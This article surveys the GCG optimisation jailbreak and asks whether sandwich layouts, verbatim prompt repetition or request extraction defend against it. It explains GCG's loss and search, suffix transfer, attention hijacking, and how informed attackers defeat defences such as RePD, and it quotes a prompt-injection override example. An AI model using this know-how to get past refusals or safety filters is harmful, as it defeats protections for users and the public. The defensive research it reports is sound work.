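# Prompt repetition and rearrangement as defences against optimised jailbreaks such as GCG

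## What is an optimisation-based jailbreak, and what does it depend on?

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. People wrote the early ones by hand, often as role-play. In 2023 researchers published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that automates the work. GCG searches for an adversarial string, a short sequence of tokens that makes the model comply when added before the harmful request (as a prefix) or after it (as a suffix). The string usually looks like gibberish to a human reader.

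GCG fits its string to one exact arrangement of text, so an obvious countermeasure is to change the arrangement before the model reads it. The software around the model can put the core request (the part of the prompt that says what the user wants done) both before and after the rest of the prompt, which is called a sandwich layout. It can also feed in the entire prompt twice, which is called verbatim repetition. Either way, the text around the string differs from the text used in the search. It is hard to say whether this stops the string from working, because few people have tested these layouts directly against GCG. The answer depends largely on how tightly the search ties a string to its surroundings.

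### Tokens, attention and refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete.

Most chat models use causal attention, so the model's representation of each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. A suffix placed after a request therefore cannot change how the model represents the request, and the attack can act only through the suffix itself and the tokens that follow it. If the same string comes before the request, it can affect how the model represents every token of the request.

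*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) explains that chat software wraps each message in special tokens that mark where it starts and ends and who wrote it. The user's text is therefore always followed by the chat tokens, the fixed tokens that end the user's turn and open the model's reply. They are the last tokens in the input before the answer begins, and they can draw on everything before them. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that jailbreaks which had worked failed once the attention link from GCG suffixes to the chat tokens was cut, so much of the attack seems to depend on this link.

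Optimisation-based jailbreaks also depend on how models are trained to refuse. Developers fine-tune the model to refuse harmful prompts, but as Dotsinski and Eustratiadis point out, this does not explicitly remove the harmful knowledge the model learned from its original training text. The first few words of the reply are a good target for an attack because the model has learned to begin with a refusal but can still produce the harmful answer.

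### How GCG finds a string

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed GCG to search for a string that makes the model begin its reply affirmatively, for example with "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The search does not need to target any particular harmful text, because a model that has begun by agreeing is expected to carry on. The target includes the restatement because a search for "Sure" alone might find a string that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", which would lead the model to agree and tell a joke instead of answering the original request.

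The loss measures how far the model is from giving that opening. Write x for the whole input and t₁ to t_H for the tokens of the target phrase. Then

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)]

The loss is the negative log-probability of the target phrase. At a loss of zero, the model would be certain to begin its response with that phrase. The attacker can change only the tokens of the adversarial string, while the request and the chat tokens stay fixed.

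Testing every vocabulary item in every position of the string would cost far too much, so GCG uses gradients to narrow the field. One step goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each token of the string. It gives a cheap linear estimate of how the loss would change if another token stood in that place.
2. For each position, shortlist the k replacement tokens with the best estimates.
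3. Build a batch of B candidates, each a copy of the current string with one swap drawn at random from the shortlists, and run the model on all of them to get their true losses.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and begin again from there.

Zou and colleagues used strings of 20 tokens and ran the attack for 500 steps. At each step, they shortlisted k = 256 replacements for each token, giving 5,120 possible swaps, and tested B = 512 candidates drawn from them. A full run therefore tests 256,000 candidates.

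A toy version makes the procedure easier to follow. Take a three-token string, [A] [B] [C], with a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a 10% chance of the target phrase. Let k be 2, and suppose the gradients shortlist [D] and [E] for the first position, [F] and [G] for the second, and [H] and [J] for the third. A batch of four might come out as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | True loss | Probability of the target phrase |
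|---|---|---|
| [D] [B] [C] | 2.10 | 12% |
| [A] [F] [C] | 1.90 | 15% |
| [A] [G] [C] | 1.61 | 20% |
| [A] [B] [H] | 2.45 | 9% |

GCG keeps [A] [G] [C]. Step 3 runs the model because a swap shortlisted using the gradient can still raise the true loss, as [H] did in the last row. The result also depends on chance, since [E] and [J] were never tried and one of them might have beaten [G]. The next step recomputes the gradients because the value of a swap depends on the neighbouring tokens. For example, [D] helped a little in front of [B] but may do harm in front of [G].

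AutoPrompt, an earlier algorithm, is nearly the same as GCG, except that it picks one position per step and tests swaps only there. That small difference mattered when Zou and colleagues tried to make the open model Vicuna-7B output exact harmful sentences. GCG succeeded for 88% of them and AutoPrompt for 25%.

### What the finished string is fitted to

The loss always depends on more than the string itself. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design new attack algorithms, uses the same kind of loss and defines its input as the system prompt, chat template, user's query and suffix, all in the format the model expects. The search therefore optimises the string for one set of weights and one position, after a given request and before given chat tokens. Layout defences rely on this dependence. If the string is moved or new text is added after it, the loss is unknown until it is measured.

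Optimised suffixes are less specific to one request than the loss suggests, though. Zou and colleagues also built universal suffixes by summing gradients and losses over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The same method can optimise a suffix against several models at once. Even suffixes optimised for a single request work on others to some extent. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examined more than a thousand such suffixes for Gemma2. Most worked on over 2% of the harmful instructions tested, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

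In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why some suffixes transfer to other requests. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models, 100 per request, changing only the random seed. Some suffixes failed on their own request but succeeded on others. To explain this, they used the refusal direction identified in earlier work, which is the average internal activation at the last token of harmful prompts minus the average at the last token of harmless ones. Adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless prompts, and subtracting it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. Suffixes that pushed activations furthest away from the refusal direction transferred best, and requests whose activations aligned strongly with it were harder to jailbreak. Similarity of meaning between two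 requests predicted little about whether a suffix would transfer between them.

These are correlations, backed by some interventions, on models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, but they suggest that a strong suffix works largely by weakening refusal in general. Such a suffix should lose less of its effect when the surrounding text changes than one that depends on the wording of a single request. Zou and colleagues also found that suffixes can keep working when joined to other text, though how well varies by model. When they combined three finished suffixes into one, success on GPT-3.5 rose from 47.4% to 79.6%. On GPT-4 it fell from 29.1% to 24.2%, because the model more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification.

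### Access to the model

GCG uses gradients, which an attacker needs the model's weights to compute. An attack that relies on this access is called white-box, and anyone can run one on an open-weight model. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes token-level attacks like GCG from embedding-level attacks, which adjust the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Anyone can paste a GCG string into a chat window because it is text, but only someone running the model can feed it adjusted vectors.

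An attacker can optimise a string on an open model and then try to transfer it to a closed one. Zou and colleagues saw transfer improve over the first half of a run and then decline, which they interpreted as overfitting to the source models. Transfer also depends on which source model is used. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder of two models to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

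An attacker who has neither the target model's weights nor a suitable surrogate model can still send queries to the target and adjust them based on its responses. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of jailbreaks, classes both this method and transfer from a surrogate as black-box attacks, because in both the attacker sees only the target's inputs and outputs.

Attacks also differ in whether they account for the defence. A fixed attack is prepared without regard to the defence and then run against it, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the defended system. This distinction is separate from how much access the attacker has to the model. A string optimised with full access to the bare model is still a fixed attack if it then passes through a layout its maker never considered. *Claudini* recounts that, in research on adversarial attacks, tests with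 fixed attacks have systematically overstated how well defences work. A layout that stops a finished GCG string may still fail against an attacker who knows the layout and includes it in the loss.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who makes a harmful request and adds an adversarial string to get the model to answer it. A prompt injection comes instead from a third party, who hides instructions in something the model reads for an honest user, such as a web page or an email.

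GCG-type searches can be used for prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. *Claudini* tested injection by adding an optimised suffix to ordinary instructions, in the part of the input reserved for untrusted content, to make the model output one fixed word. The target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier method succeeded in 82% of cases, and the best agent-designed method succeeded in all of them.

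Repeating the core request has different effects under prompt injection and under a jailbreak. When instructions have been injected, repetition restates the honest user's request, which competes with them. Under a jailbreak, it restates the attacker's own request, which can help only if the model is more likely to recognise and refuse that request when it appears again away from the optimised string. A good result against injection therefore does not show that the defence works against GCG jailbreaks, which need a separate test.

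### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. A person or a program must judge which answers are harmful, and the choice of judge can change the ASR by tens of percentage points.

Much early work judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking the reply against a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about thirty strings, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", so a page of nonsense would count as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the same GCG attacks with a phrase list and with GPT-4o as the judge. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success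 rate was 93.3% with the phrase list and 62.6% with GPT-4o. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

Model judges make mistakes too. Xu and colleagues compared several with human labels. The best, a panel of cooperating models, gave an attack success rate within 0.34 points of the human figure, while a simple yes-or-no prompt was off by 11.66 points. The errors often came from surface cues such as the word "sure", which is a problem when judging GCG attacks because GCG's target phrase starts with that word. Model judges can still be accurate. Ball and colleagues found 98.65% agreement between people and their judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

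The measured success of defences that repeat or rearrange the prompt also depends on how replies are scored. If a rearranged prompt makes the model ramble, a test that only looks for refusal phrases will count the attack as successful, even though a careful judge would count it as failed.

Two collections of harmful requests recur in this literature. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published alongside GCG, has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and about 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes HarmBench, from 2024, as a standardised evaluation framework with its own trained classifier as judge.

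### GCG since 2023

GCG's best-known results are now dated. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that one universal suffix worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes made on open models worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 according to the paper's table (the text gives 53.6%), and only 2.1% to Claude 2. These transfer figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because they count a request as broken if any one of several suffixes worked.

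Later measurements are mostly lower. None of them used a rearranged prompt as a defence, so they provide a baseline for such a defence.

*AmpleGCG-Plus* (October 2024) lists success rates for transferred GCG suffixes of 12% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0% on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which presents a stronger descendant of GCG, reports 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo for a suffix made on Vicuna, but describes its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and on Gemini 1.5 and 2 Flash as low. All of these targets are now old. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) says that the latest models defend better against GCG suffixes, but does not measure this.

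Attacks with access to the weights have mixed success. Tan and colleagues reached a success rate of only 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model of 2025, and took the decline across their three models as a sign that larger models resist better. Their evidence is thin because the models come from three different developers, so they differ in more than size, and the search tested about 20,000 candidates per run, less than a tenth as many as the original attack. Small models can resist as well. With GPT-4 as the judge, *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found success rates of 10–11% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, whether the search placed its string before or after the request.

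Better algorithms make these attacks much more successful. *Claudini* tested 33 existing methods, most of them descended from GCG, against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing method got 47.5% of harmful queries labelled safe, and algorithms devised by AI agents reached 80%. Getting a filter to label a message safe is a different task from getting a chatbot to answer it, so the 80% does not contradict the 4.0%. It does show that a weak result for plain GCG is a poor guide to what optimisation can achieve with more effort.

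Xu and colleagues tested ten models against a relative of GCG that is guided by the model's output probabilities, but they did not benchmark GCG itself. The attack succeeded 91–97% of the time on four older or smaller models and 0–5% of the time on o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. Xu and colleagues call this a qualitative leap in the newest generation, yet the same attack succeeded 99% of the time on DeepSeek-v3 and 95% of the time on Qwen3-235B, which was released in 2025. How a developer trains and guards a model seems to matter more than the year it came out.

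There appear to be no published GCG results for the closed models of 2026. Part of the reason may be that these models now have other safeguards around them. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the main one in production is a dedicated classifier that screens the exchange. Optimised attacks now target these safeguards too. The same paper cites Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a 2026 method that uses only queries and has found universal prefixes that get past deployed safeguards. On a large commercial service, a layout defence would therefore be one layer among several. It is more useful to someone who hosts an open-weight model with few other safeguards, but there the attacker can download the same weights and compute the gradients.

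## What exactly does the defender repeat or move?

Here R is the core request and A is the adversarial string. In a GCG suffix attack, the prompt is R A. Verbatim repetition turns it into R A R A, and the sandwich layout turns it into R (R A) R, where the brackets hold the user's full prompt. The defender can also move the request to the end without copying it, which gives A R.

### Where the string ends up

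Suppose R is 10 tokens long and A is 20, the length Zou and colleagues used. Positions in the table start at the first token of the user's text because the fixed tokens before it are the same in every layout.

| Layout | Order | Positions of A | Tokens between the last A and the chat tokens | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | R A | 11–30 | 0 | 30 |
| Verbatim repetition | R A R A | 11–30 and 41–60 | 0 | 60 |
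| Sandwich | R (R A) R | 21–40 | 10 | 50 |
| Request moved to the end | A R | 1–20 | 10 | 30 |

Verbatim repetition, which can also raise accuracy on ordinary tasks, leaves much of the context around the adversarial suffix A unchanged. The second copy of A sits directly between the request R and the chat tokens, as A did during the attacker's search, except that 30 more tokens now come before them. The first copy of A is now followed by R instead of the chat tokens, but the chat tokens can still attend to both copies.

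The sandwich puts ten tokens between A and the chat tokens. These ten contain none of the adversarial string, but they come after A, so causal attention lets A affect how the model represents them. The two copies of R at positions 1–20 come before A, so A cannot affect their representations. The sandwich also leaves R directly before A, as in the search, so most of the change is to the right of A.

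Moving the request to the end gives the same 10-token gap without making the prompt longer, but the only copy of R then follows A, so A can affect every token of R. This layout also does nothing against an adversarial prefix, because a prefix attack already has the form A R. That is a serious weakness, since *Beyond Suffixes* found prefixes and suffixes about equally successful in its tests. The sandwich turns a prefix attack into R (A R) R, which widens the gap between A and the chat tokens from 10 tokens to 20.

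Two other defences use repetition as a test and leave the prompt that the model answers unchanged. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) has the model repeat its own finished answer and treats a refusal as a sign of harm. On Llama-2-7B, at a setting that catches 90% of harmful answers, this wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, compared with 24.8% when the model classified the answer instead. *SPIN* (Zhou, Yang and Mao, 2024) asks the model to repeat the user's input and flags the prompt if the copy differs too much from it. GCG strings tend to fail this test because their tokens are too random for the model to reproduce.

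### A layout borrowed from prompt injection

Developers first used the sandwich against prompt injection. In 2022 they were building products on GPT-3 that joined a fixed instruction to the user's text. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted an example with an instruction to translate some text into French. The text contained its own instruction to ignore the first one and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Willison (2022) named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

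In Goodside's example, the instruction came first and the attacker's text came last. *Defensive Measures*, a page of the online guide Learn Prompting, describes two remedies. Post-prompting, which it credits to Christoph Mark, reverses the order and corresponds to A R. The sandwich, which it credits to Altryne, keeps the instruction at the start and adds a reminder at the end: "Remember, you are translating the above text to French."

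The page is undated, but all its references are from 2022 and the latest one with a full date is from 5 December, so the sandwich was probably in circulation by about the end of that year. The guide says it should be more secure than post-prompting but gives no test results. Schulhoff's *Sandwich Defense*, a page of the same guide last updated in October 2024, adds that the layout is vulnerable to a known attack.

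Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) soon formalised the idea in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. They write the normal input as s ⊕ x, where s is the instruction, x is the data and ⊕ joins two strings. An attacker replaces x with a compromised version, x̃. The sandwich is then s ⊕ x̃ ⊕ s′, where s′ restates the task in case x̃ has drawn the model away from it. *Robustness via Referencing* (2025) defines it in essentially the same way. The layout is still used for agents, which read web pages and other tool results as they work. In the version tested in *RAISED* (2026), the software restates the user's task after every new tool response.

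The layout differs for jailbreaks. An ordinary injection prompt contains the instruction once, and the sandwich adds a second copy. A jailbreak prompt already contains R, so putting a copy at each end makes three. The wording of the reminder also matters, because "Remember, your task is to" suits an honest user's request but encourages the model to comply with a harmful one. A plain copy of R seems safer, although nobody appears to have compared the two against GCG.

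### Finding the request inside a jailbreak

The larger difficulty is that the defender does not know what R is. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the data but not the instruction, which the user or the application sets. The software therefore has a trusted copy of the instruction to repeat. In a jailbreak, the same person types both R and A into the same box. In the example above, the software receives 30 tokens with nothing to show that the request ends at the tenth.

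The software must extract the request R before it can build either a sandwich (R A R) or the reordered prompt A R, where A is the adversarial suffix. Verbatim repetition copies the whole prompt, so it needs no extraction, but it also leaves A next to the chat tokens.

Wang, Liu and Xiao (2024), in *RePD*, use a language model to do the extraction. They treat most jailbreaks as a core question embedded in a template, and they count a GCG string as one kind of template. When a prompt arrives, RePD goes through these steps:

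1. The software compares the prompt with a database of known jailbreak templates and retrieves the closest match.
2. It inserts a question chosen at random into that template. This makes a sample jailbreak whose two parts the software already knows.
3. It shows the model the sample, already separated into template and question, and tells the model to separate the user's prompt in the same way.
4. The model states the user's request at the start of its reply, and then answers or refuses it.

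If the prompt is harmful, the reply should state [R], call it a harmful question and decline to answer.

RePD resembles a sandwich in that it restates the core request, but its results are not direct evidence for the sandwich layout. A sandwich restates the request in the prompt, whereas RePD has the model restate it in its reply, after the chat tokens. RePD also places its instructions after the user's prompt, so A no longer sits directly before the chat tokens. The instructions ask the model to open with the user's request, whereas GCG has optimised A for an affirmative opening. They also remind the model to refuse harmful requests. Any of these features of the instructions could weaken an attack without help from the extraction.

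Wang and colleagues tested RePD on six versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 against attacks including GCG, three other automated methods, handwritten templates, and requests disguised by translation or encoding. They checked replies against a list of refusal phrases, then had GPT-4 judge the rest. They also tested RePD-M, which uses one model to extract the question and another to answer it.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues assumed the attacker knows how RePD works. They compared a version with fixed instructions to one that randomly replaces words in the instructions with similar ones for each query. The table gives the attack success rates.

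| Model | RePD, mixed attacks | RePD-M, mixed attacks | RePD with fixed wording, informed attacker | RePD with random wording, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 26% | 6% | 76% | 6% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 18% | 6% | 73% | 3% |
| Vicuna-1.5-33B | 12% | 4% | 71% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 13% | 1% | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-2-13B | 11% | 2% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4% | 1% | 42% | 4% |

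On the mixed attacks, RePD did better than having GPT paraphrase the prompt, which let through 8–41% of them. RePD wrongly refused 1–6% of harmless questions. But with fixed wording, an informed attacker got through most of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. Attackers can also target the extraction step, because the model that looks for R has to read A as well.

Randomising the wording seems to help a great deal, but the test may overstate the benefit. Wang and colleagues left most of the attacks' settings at their defaults and do not mention a search that averages over many random wordings, which a determined attacker would probably try. The size of the effect is also odd. On Vicuna-7B, informed attacks succeeded 6% of the time against the randomised version, while the general mix of attacks, which included handwritten templates that Wang and colleagues call very weak,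 succeeded 26% of the time against RePD.

The paper's figures are inconsistent in other places too. For Vicuna-7B with retrieval, one table gives a success rate of 26% and another gives 12%, while the text gives 31% for Vicuna without naming a size. The introduction puts the average false-positive rate at 8.2%, higher than any false-positive rate its tables list for RePD. None of the published numbers is for GCG alone. The ranking of the variants is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

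The retrieved sample appears to improve extraction. When Wang and colleagues removed it and only told the model to state the real question first, the attack success rate rose from 12% to 34% on Vicuna-7B and from 6% to 22% on Llama-2-7B. They also tested RePD on attacks that were missing from the database, and report that success rose only slightly and stayed below 15%. This matters for GCG because each search can produce a string that no database contains.

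### Is the extraction doing the work?

A defender who can extract R has no obvious reason to build a sandwich. The software could discard A and send R alone, and a model with good safety training should refuse a harmful request in plain form.

RePD-M is close to this design because its second model answers the extracted question. It let through far fewer attacks than ordinary RePD but took roughly twice as long to run. The comparison does not prove that removing A caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues attribute it to giving each model a single job, which could also be the reason.

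Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, describe a filter that splits the prompt into sentence-like pieces, uses a small classifier to label each piece as ordinary or adversarial, and deletes the adversarial ones. They attacked it with suffixes from AmpleGCG and AmpleGCG-Plus, language models that generate GCG-style strings. They counted a request as broken if any of 20 suffixes worked on it, according to HarmBench's classifier.

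| Target and source of suffixes | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AmpleGCG-Plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5, AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, AmpleGCG-Plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

These results are direct evidence about GCG-style suffixes, but they cover deletion, not a new layout, and the attacker did not optimise against the filter. Even so, deleting the string stopped nearly every attack on Llama 2, so adding copies of R in a sandwich could improve very little on that.

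Sending R alone works only if the model refuses R. Khachaturov and Mullins left Vicuna out of their tests because it gave harmful answers to 53.5% of the requests with no suffix. A sandwich would have the same problem, since repeating a request does not help if the model would answer it anyway. RePD-M's much lower 6% on Vicuna-7B is not directly comparable, because that test used different requests and a different judge, and RePD's prompts include a reminder to refuse.

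A stronger reason to keep the whole prompt is that honest users need their context. Someone might ask "Which of these two contracts ends sooner?" and paste both contracts below the question. If the defence keeps only the question, the model cannot answer it. Wang and colleagues could not have seen this problem in their data, because their 200 harmless prompts were one-sentence questions, generated by ChatGPT, with no context to lose. RePD-M's false-positive rate of 0–2% therefore does not show that it would be usable for longer prompts.

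A filter that deletes only suspicious pieces does less damage. Khachaturov and Mullins measured accuracy on five ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5% on the two where the model writes out an answer. Losses were larger on some multiple-choice tests, reaching 5.1% on WinoGrande with Llama-3.1-8B. They also warn that the classifier may mistake unusual but innocent text for an attack. Code and lists of product numbers seem likely to be misclassified this way.

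If the software extracts the wrong sentence, an honest user loses little, because a sandwich deletes nothing and the model still has the full prompt. But the same mistake can be very useful to an attacker. Khachaturov and Mullins's filter removed 76.4% of suffixes completely, and in one of the failures, two ordinary-looking words left over from the suffix were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. If a sandwich were built from that output, every copy of R would contain the leftover words, and in the last copy they would sit directly before the chat tokens. In another 2.9% of cases, the filter returned an empty prompt. With nothing to repeat, the sandwich is just R A, the original attack.

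The defender can preserve context without using the sandwich, by treating the extracted request only as a check. The software would send R alone first. If the model refused, the user would get the refusal; otherwise, the software would send the full prompt. Honest users would keep their context, and A would not influence the first decision as long as the extraction was clean.

An earlier method, erase-and-check, does not need the exact boundary. As Khachaturov and Mullins describe it, the software deletes different parts of the prompt in turn and has a safety model examine what remains each time. In the 30-token example, deleting the last 20 tokens leaves exactly R. The method requires one model call for each deletion, and its guarantee covers only strings up to a chosen length.

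Checking R alone can cause false refusals because some harmless requests look alarming out of context. A user might paste an error log from a frozen program and ask "How do I kill it?" A model given only the question might refuse, whereas the sandwich would also include the log. The sandwich also needs only one call to the main model after extraction. These advantages matter only if copies of R can restore refusal while A is still in the prompt. Testing that would require comparing the sandwich with sending R alone, using the same extracted requests and GCG strings, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

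## Why might a new layout break an optimised string?

Extra copies of the request R can restore refusal only if they interfere with whatever the adversarial string A does inside the model. Researchers only partly understand what A does there. Three plausible explanations lead to different predictions for the two layouts. The predictions are for a fixed attack, with a suffix that GCG optimised on the plain prompt R A.

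The optimised string A works because of its particular tokens in their particular order. Neither layout edits A, so neither should stop it from working. A possible exception is where A meets other text, because a tokenizer can merge characters across the boundary. If the software pastes R straight after A with no line break, the last token of A may change.

**Position.** A works only directly before the chat tokens, where the search placed it. In the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models common in this research, position affects attention only through the distance between tokens. Verbatim repetition keeps the second copy of A at its original distance from the chat tokens, so the attack should still work. In the 30-token example, the sandwich moves A ten tokens further away, so the attack should fail.

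The adversarial suffix (A) works by outweighing the request (R) in the chat tokens' attention to the prompt. Verbatim repetition doubles both, which should leave the balance about the same. The sandwich layout adds two copies of R and none of A, which shifts the balance towards R. That may be enough to stop a weak suffix but not a strong one.

| Explanation | Verbatim repetition, R A R A | Sandwich, R (R A) R |
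|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | Attack survives | Attack survives |
| Position | Attack survives | Attack fails |
| Attention | Attack mostly survives | Weak suffixes fail, strong ones survive |

None of the three explanations gives much reason to expect that repeating a prompt verbatim would stop a GCG suffix. They can also be true together, since a string might dominate attention only when its exact tokens are preserved.

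### How exact does the string have to be?

Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, measured how many tokens of a suffix contribute to the attack. They gave each token a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the vector representing the token inside the model. The search then adjusted the masks along with the tokens, using this loss:

L_total = L + λ · (p₁ + … + p_n) / n

Here L is the usual GCG loss, p₁ to p_n are the masks of the n tokens, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty pushes every mask towards zero, so a token keeps a high mask only if it helps the attack. The software deleted tokens whose masks fell below a threshold and undid any deletion that raised the loss.

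In most cases, over 83% of the tokens had a high impact. With plain GCG, the method deleted an average of 7.5% of a 30-token suffix, or about two tokens, and 4.1% of a 20-token suffix, or less than one token. The largest cut was 40%, from 30 tokens to 18. After the deletions, average attack success across two Llama 2 models and Vicuna-7B stayed at 77% for the 20-token suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the 30-token ones. That three-point drop means little, because the test used 50 requests and measured success with a phrase list.

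These results fit the exact-sequence explanation but do not test it directly. Mu and colleagues deleted tokens while the search was still running, so it could adjust the remaining tokens to compensate. A finished suffix is no longer being adjusted, so it might break after a single deletion. It might also survive many deletions, as in Khachaturov and Mullins's tests, where two leftover words were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

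A clearer test of token order comes from a different kind of attack. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tests an attack on Jev, a commercial decision model that generates no text. A developer supplies a question with fixed answer options, and Jev returns a probability for each. The attacker adds a suffix to a document to flip a correct answer, for example on whether a news text is about sports, rather than to bypass a refusal. The search edits words at random, without using gradients, and keeps the suffixes that most increase the probability of the wrong answer.

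Liu and colleagues searched for one suffix on each of nine datasets, using ten documents per search, and then tested it on other documents. The suffixes flipped 122 of 264 answers, or 46%. When they shuffled the tokens of each suffix, the rate fell to zero. Smaller edits also lowered the rate, to 4% when they deleted one word that carried no request and to 3% when they replaced the answer word with its opposite. They tried only one random order per suffix, so another order might have worked.

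The same paper also reports what happens when the suffix stays intact and the text around it changes, which is closer to what a layout defence does. In the most striking case, a suffix found on full-length scientific papers flipped 90–100% of the documents in five other datasets, each with its own question. On its own dataset, that suffix flipped 50% of documents when intact, 27% after losing one word, and none once its tokens were shuffled. It therefore depended on word order but not on its original surroundings. Most suffixes transferred less well, and the average flip rate across all 72 pairings of a suffix with a new dataset was 18%.

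Adding a warning to the developer's question, which told the model to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, raised total flips from 122 to 155. Flips fell from 42 to 7 on four datasets, but on the other five the suffix flipped 29 or 30 of the 30 documents in each. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to words that the warning happened to share with those suffixes. Text that a defender adds to a prompt can therefore accidentally strengthen an attack, at least in this kind of model.

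If GCG suffixes behave in the same way, changing their characters should weaken them more than changing the text around them. Defences that edit the prompt should then work better than those that only rearrange it.

### How GCG suffixes dominate the chat tokens

The attention explanation has the most direct evidence from GCG. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied it mainly on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They combined 1,200 suffixes with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts, and scored the replies with a trained classifier.

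Their finding that the attack fails without its link to the chat tokens comes from a test on 1,000 successful jailbreaks, in which they blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking any other link stopped the attack only occasionally. Even when they wrote the first affirmative words of the reply themselves, blocking the chat-token link stopped over 60% of attacks for most suffixes, so the suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening.

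They also ran the experiment in reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request, then copied the attention output at the chat tokens from each successful run into the failed one. This made the failed attack succeed in most cases, even though the prompt still contained the failed suffix.

To measure how much the suffix contributes at this point, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. In each layer of the model, attention adds a vector to the representation of the last chat token. That vector is a sum with one contribution from every token up to that point. Each contribution depends on the attention weight the token receives and on the information it carries. Write yᵢ for the contribution of token i and y for the sum of them all. The dominance of a group of tokens T is

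D(T) = (Σ yᵢ · y) / (y · y), with the sum taken over the tokens i in T

The dot product measures how much of a contribution lies along the direction of the total. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that A contributes (4, 2), R contributes (−1, 1) and all other tokens contribute (1, 0). The total is (4, 3), and y · y is 25. The dominance of A is (4 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 25 = 0.88, while R scores −0.04 and the other tokens score 0.16. The scores always sum to 1, and a negative score means that the group's contribution points partly in the opposite direction to the total.

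Using 30 harmful requests, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text of similar length: random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, forceful but harmless orders, and handwritten jailbreak orders. GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as any of these, averaged over the upper half of the layers, while the request's contribution shrank. In some layers the suffix accounted for nearly all of the attention output. They call this effect hijacking.

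Suffixes that hijack more strongly also tend to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's average dominance score and the share of requests on which it succeeded was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma2 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62) and 0.62 at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. These correlations are moderate and come from the layers where the link was strongest; the first and last layers of Gemma2 showed none. The Gemma2 result held on 20 requests that were not used to choose the layer. The pattern also appeared among attacks that the model refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of success, and a dominant suffix can still fail.

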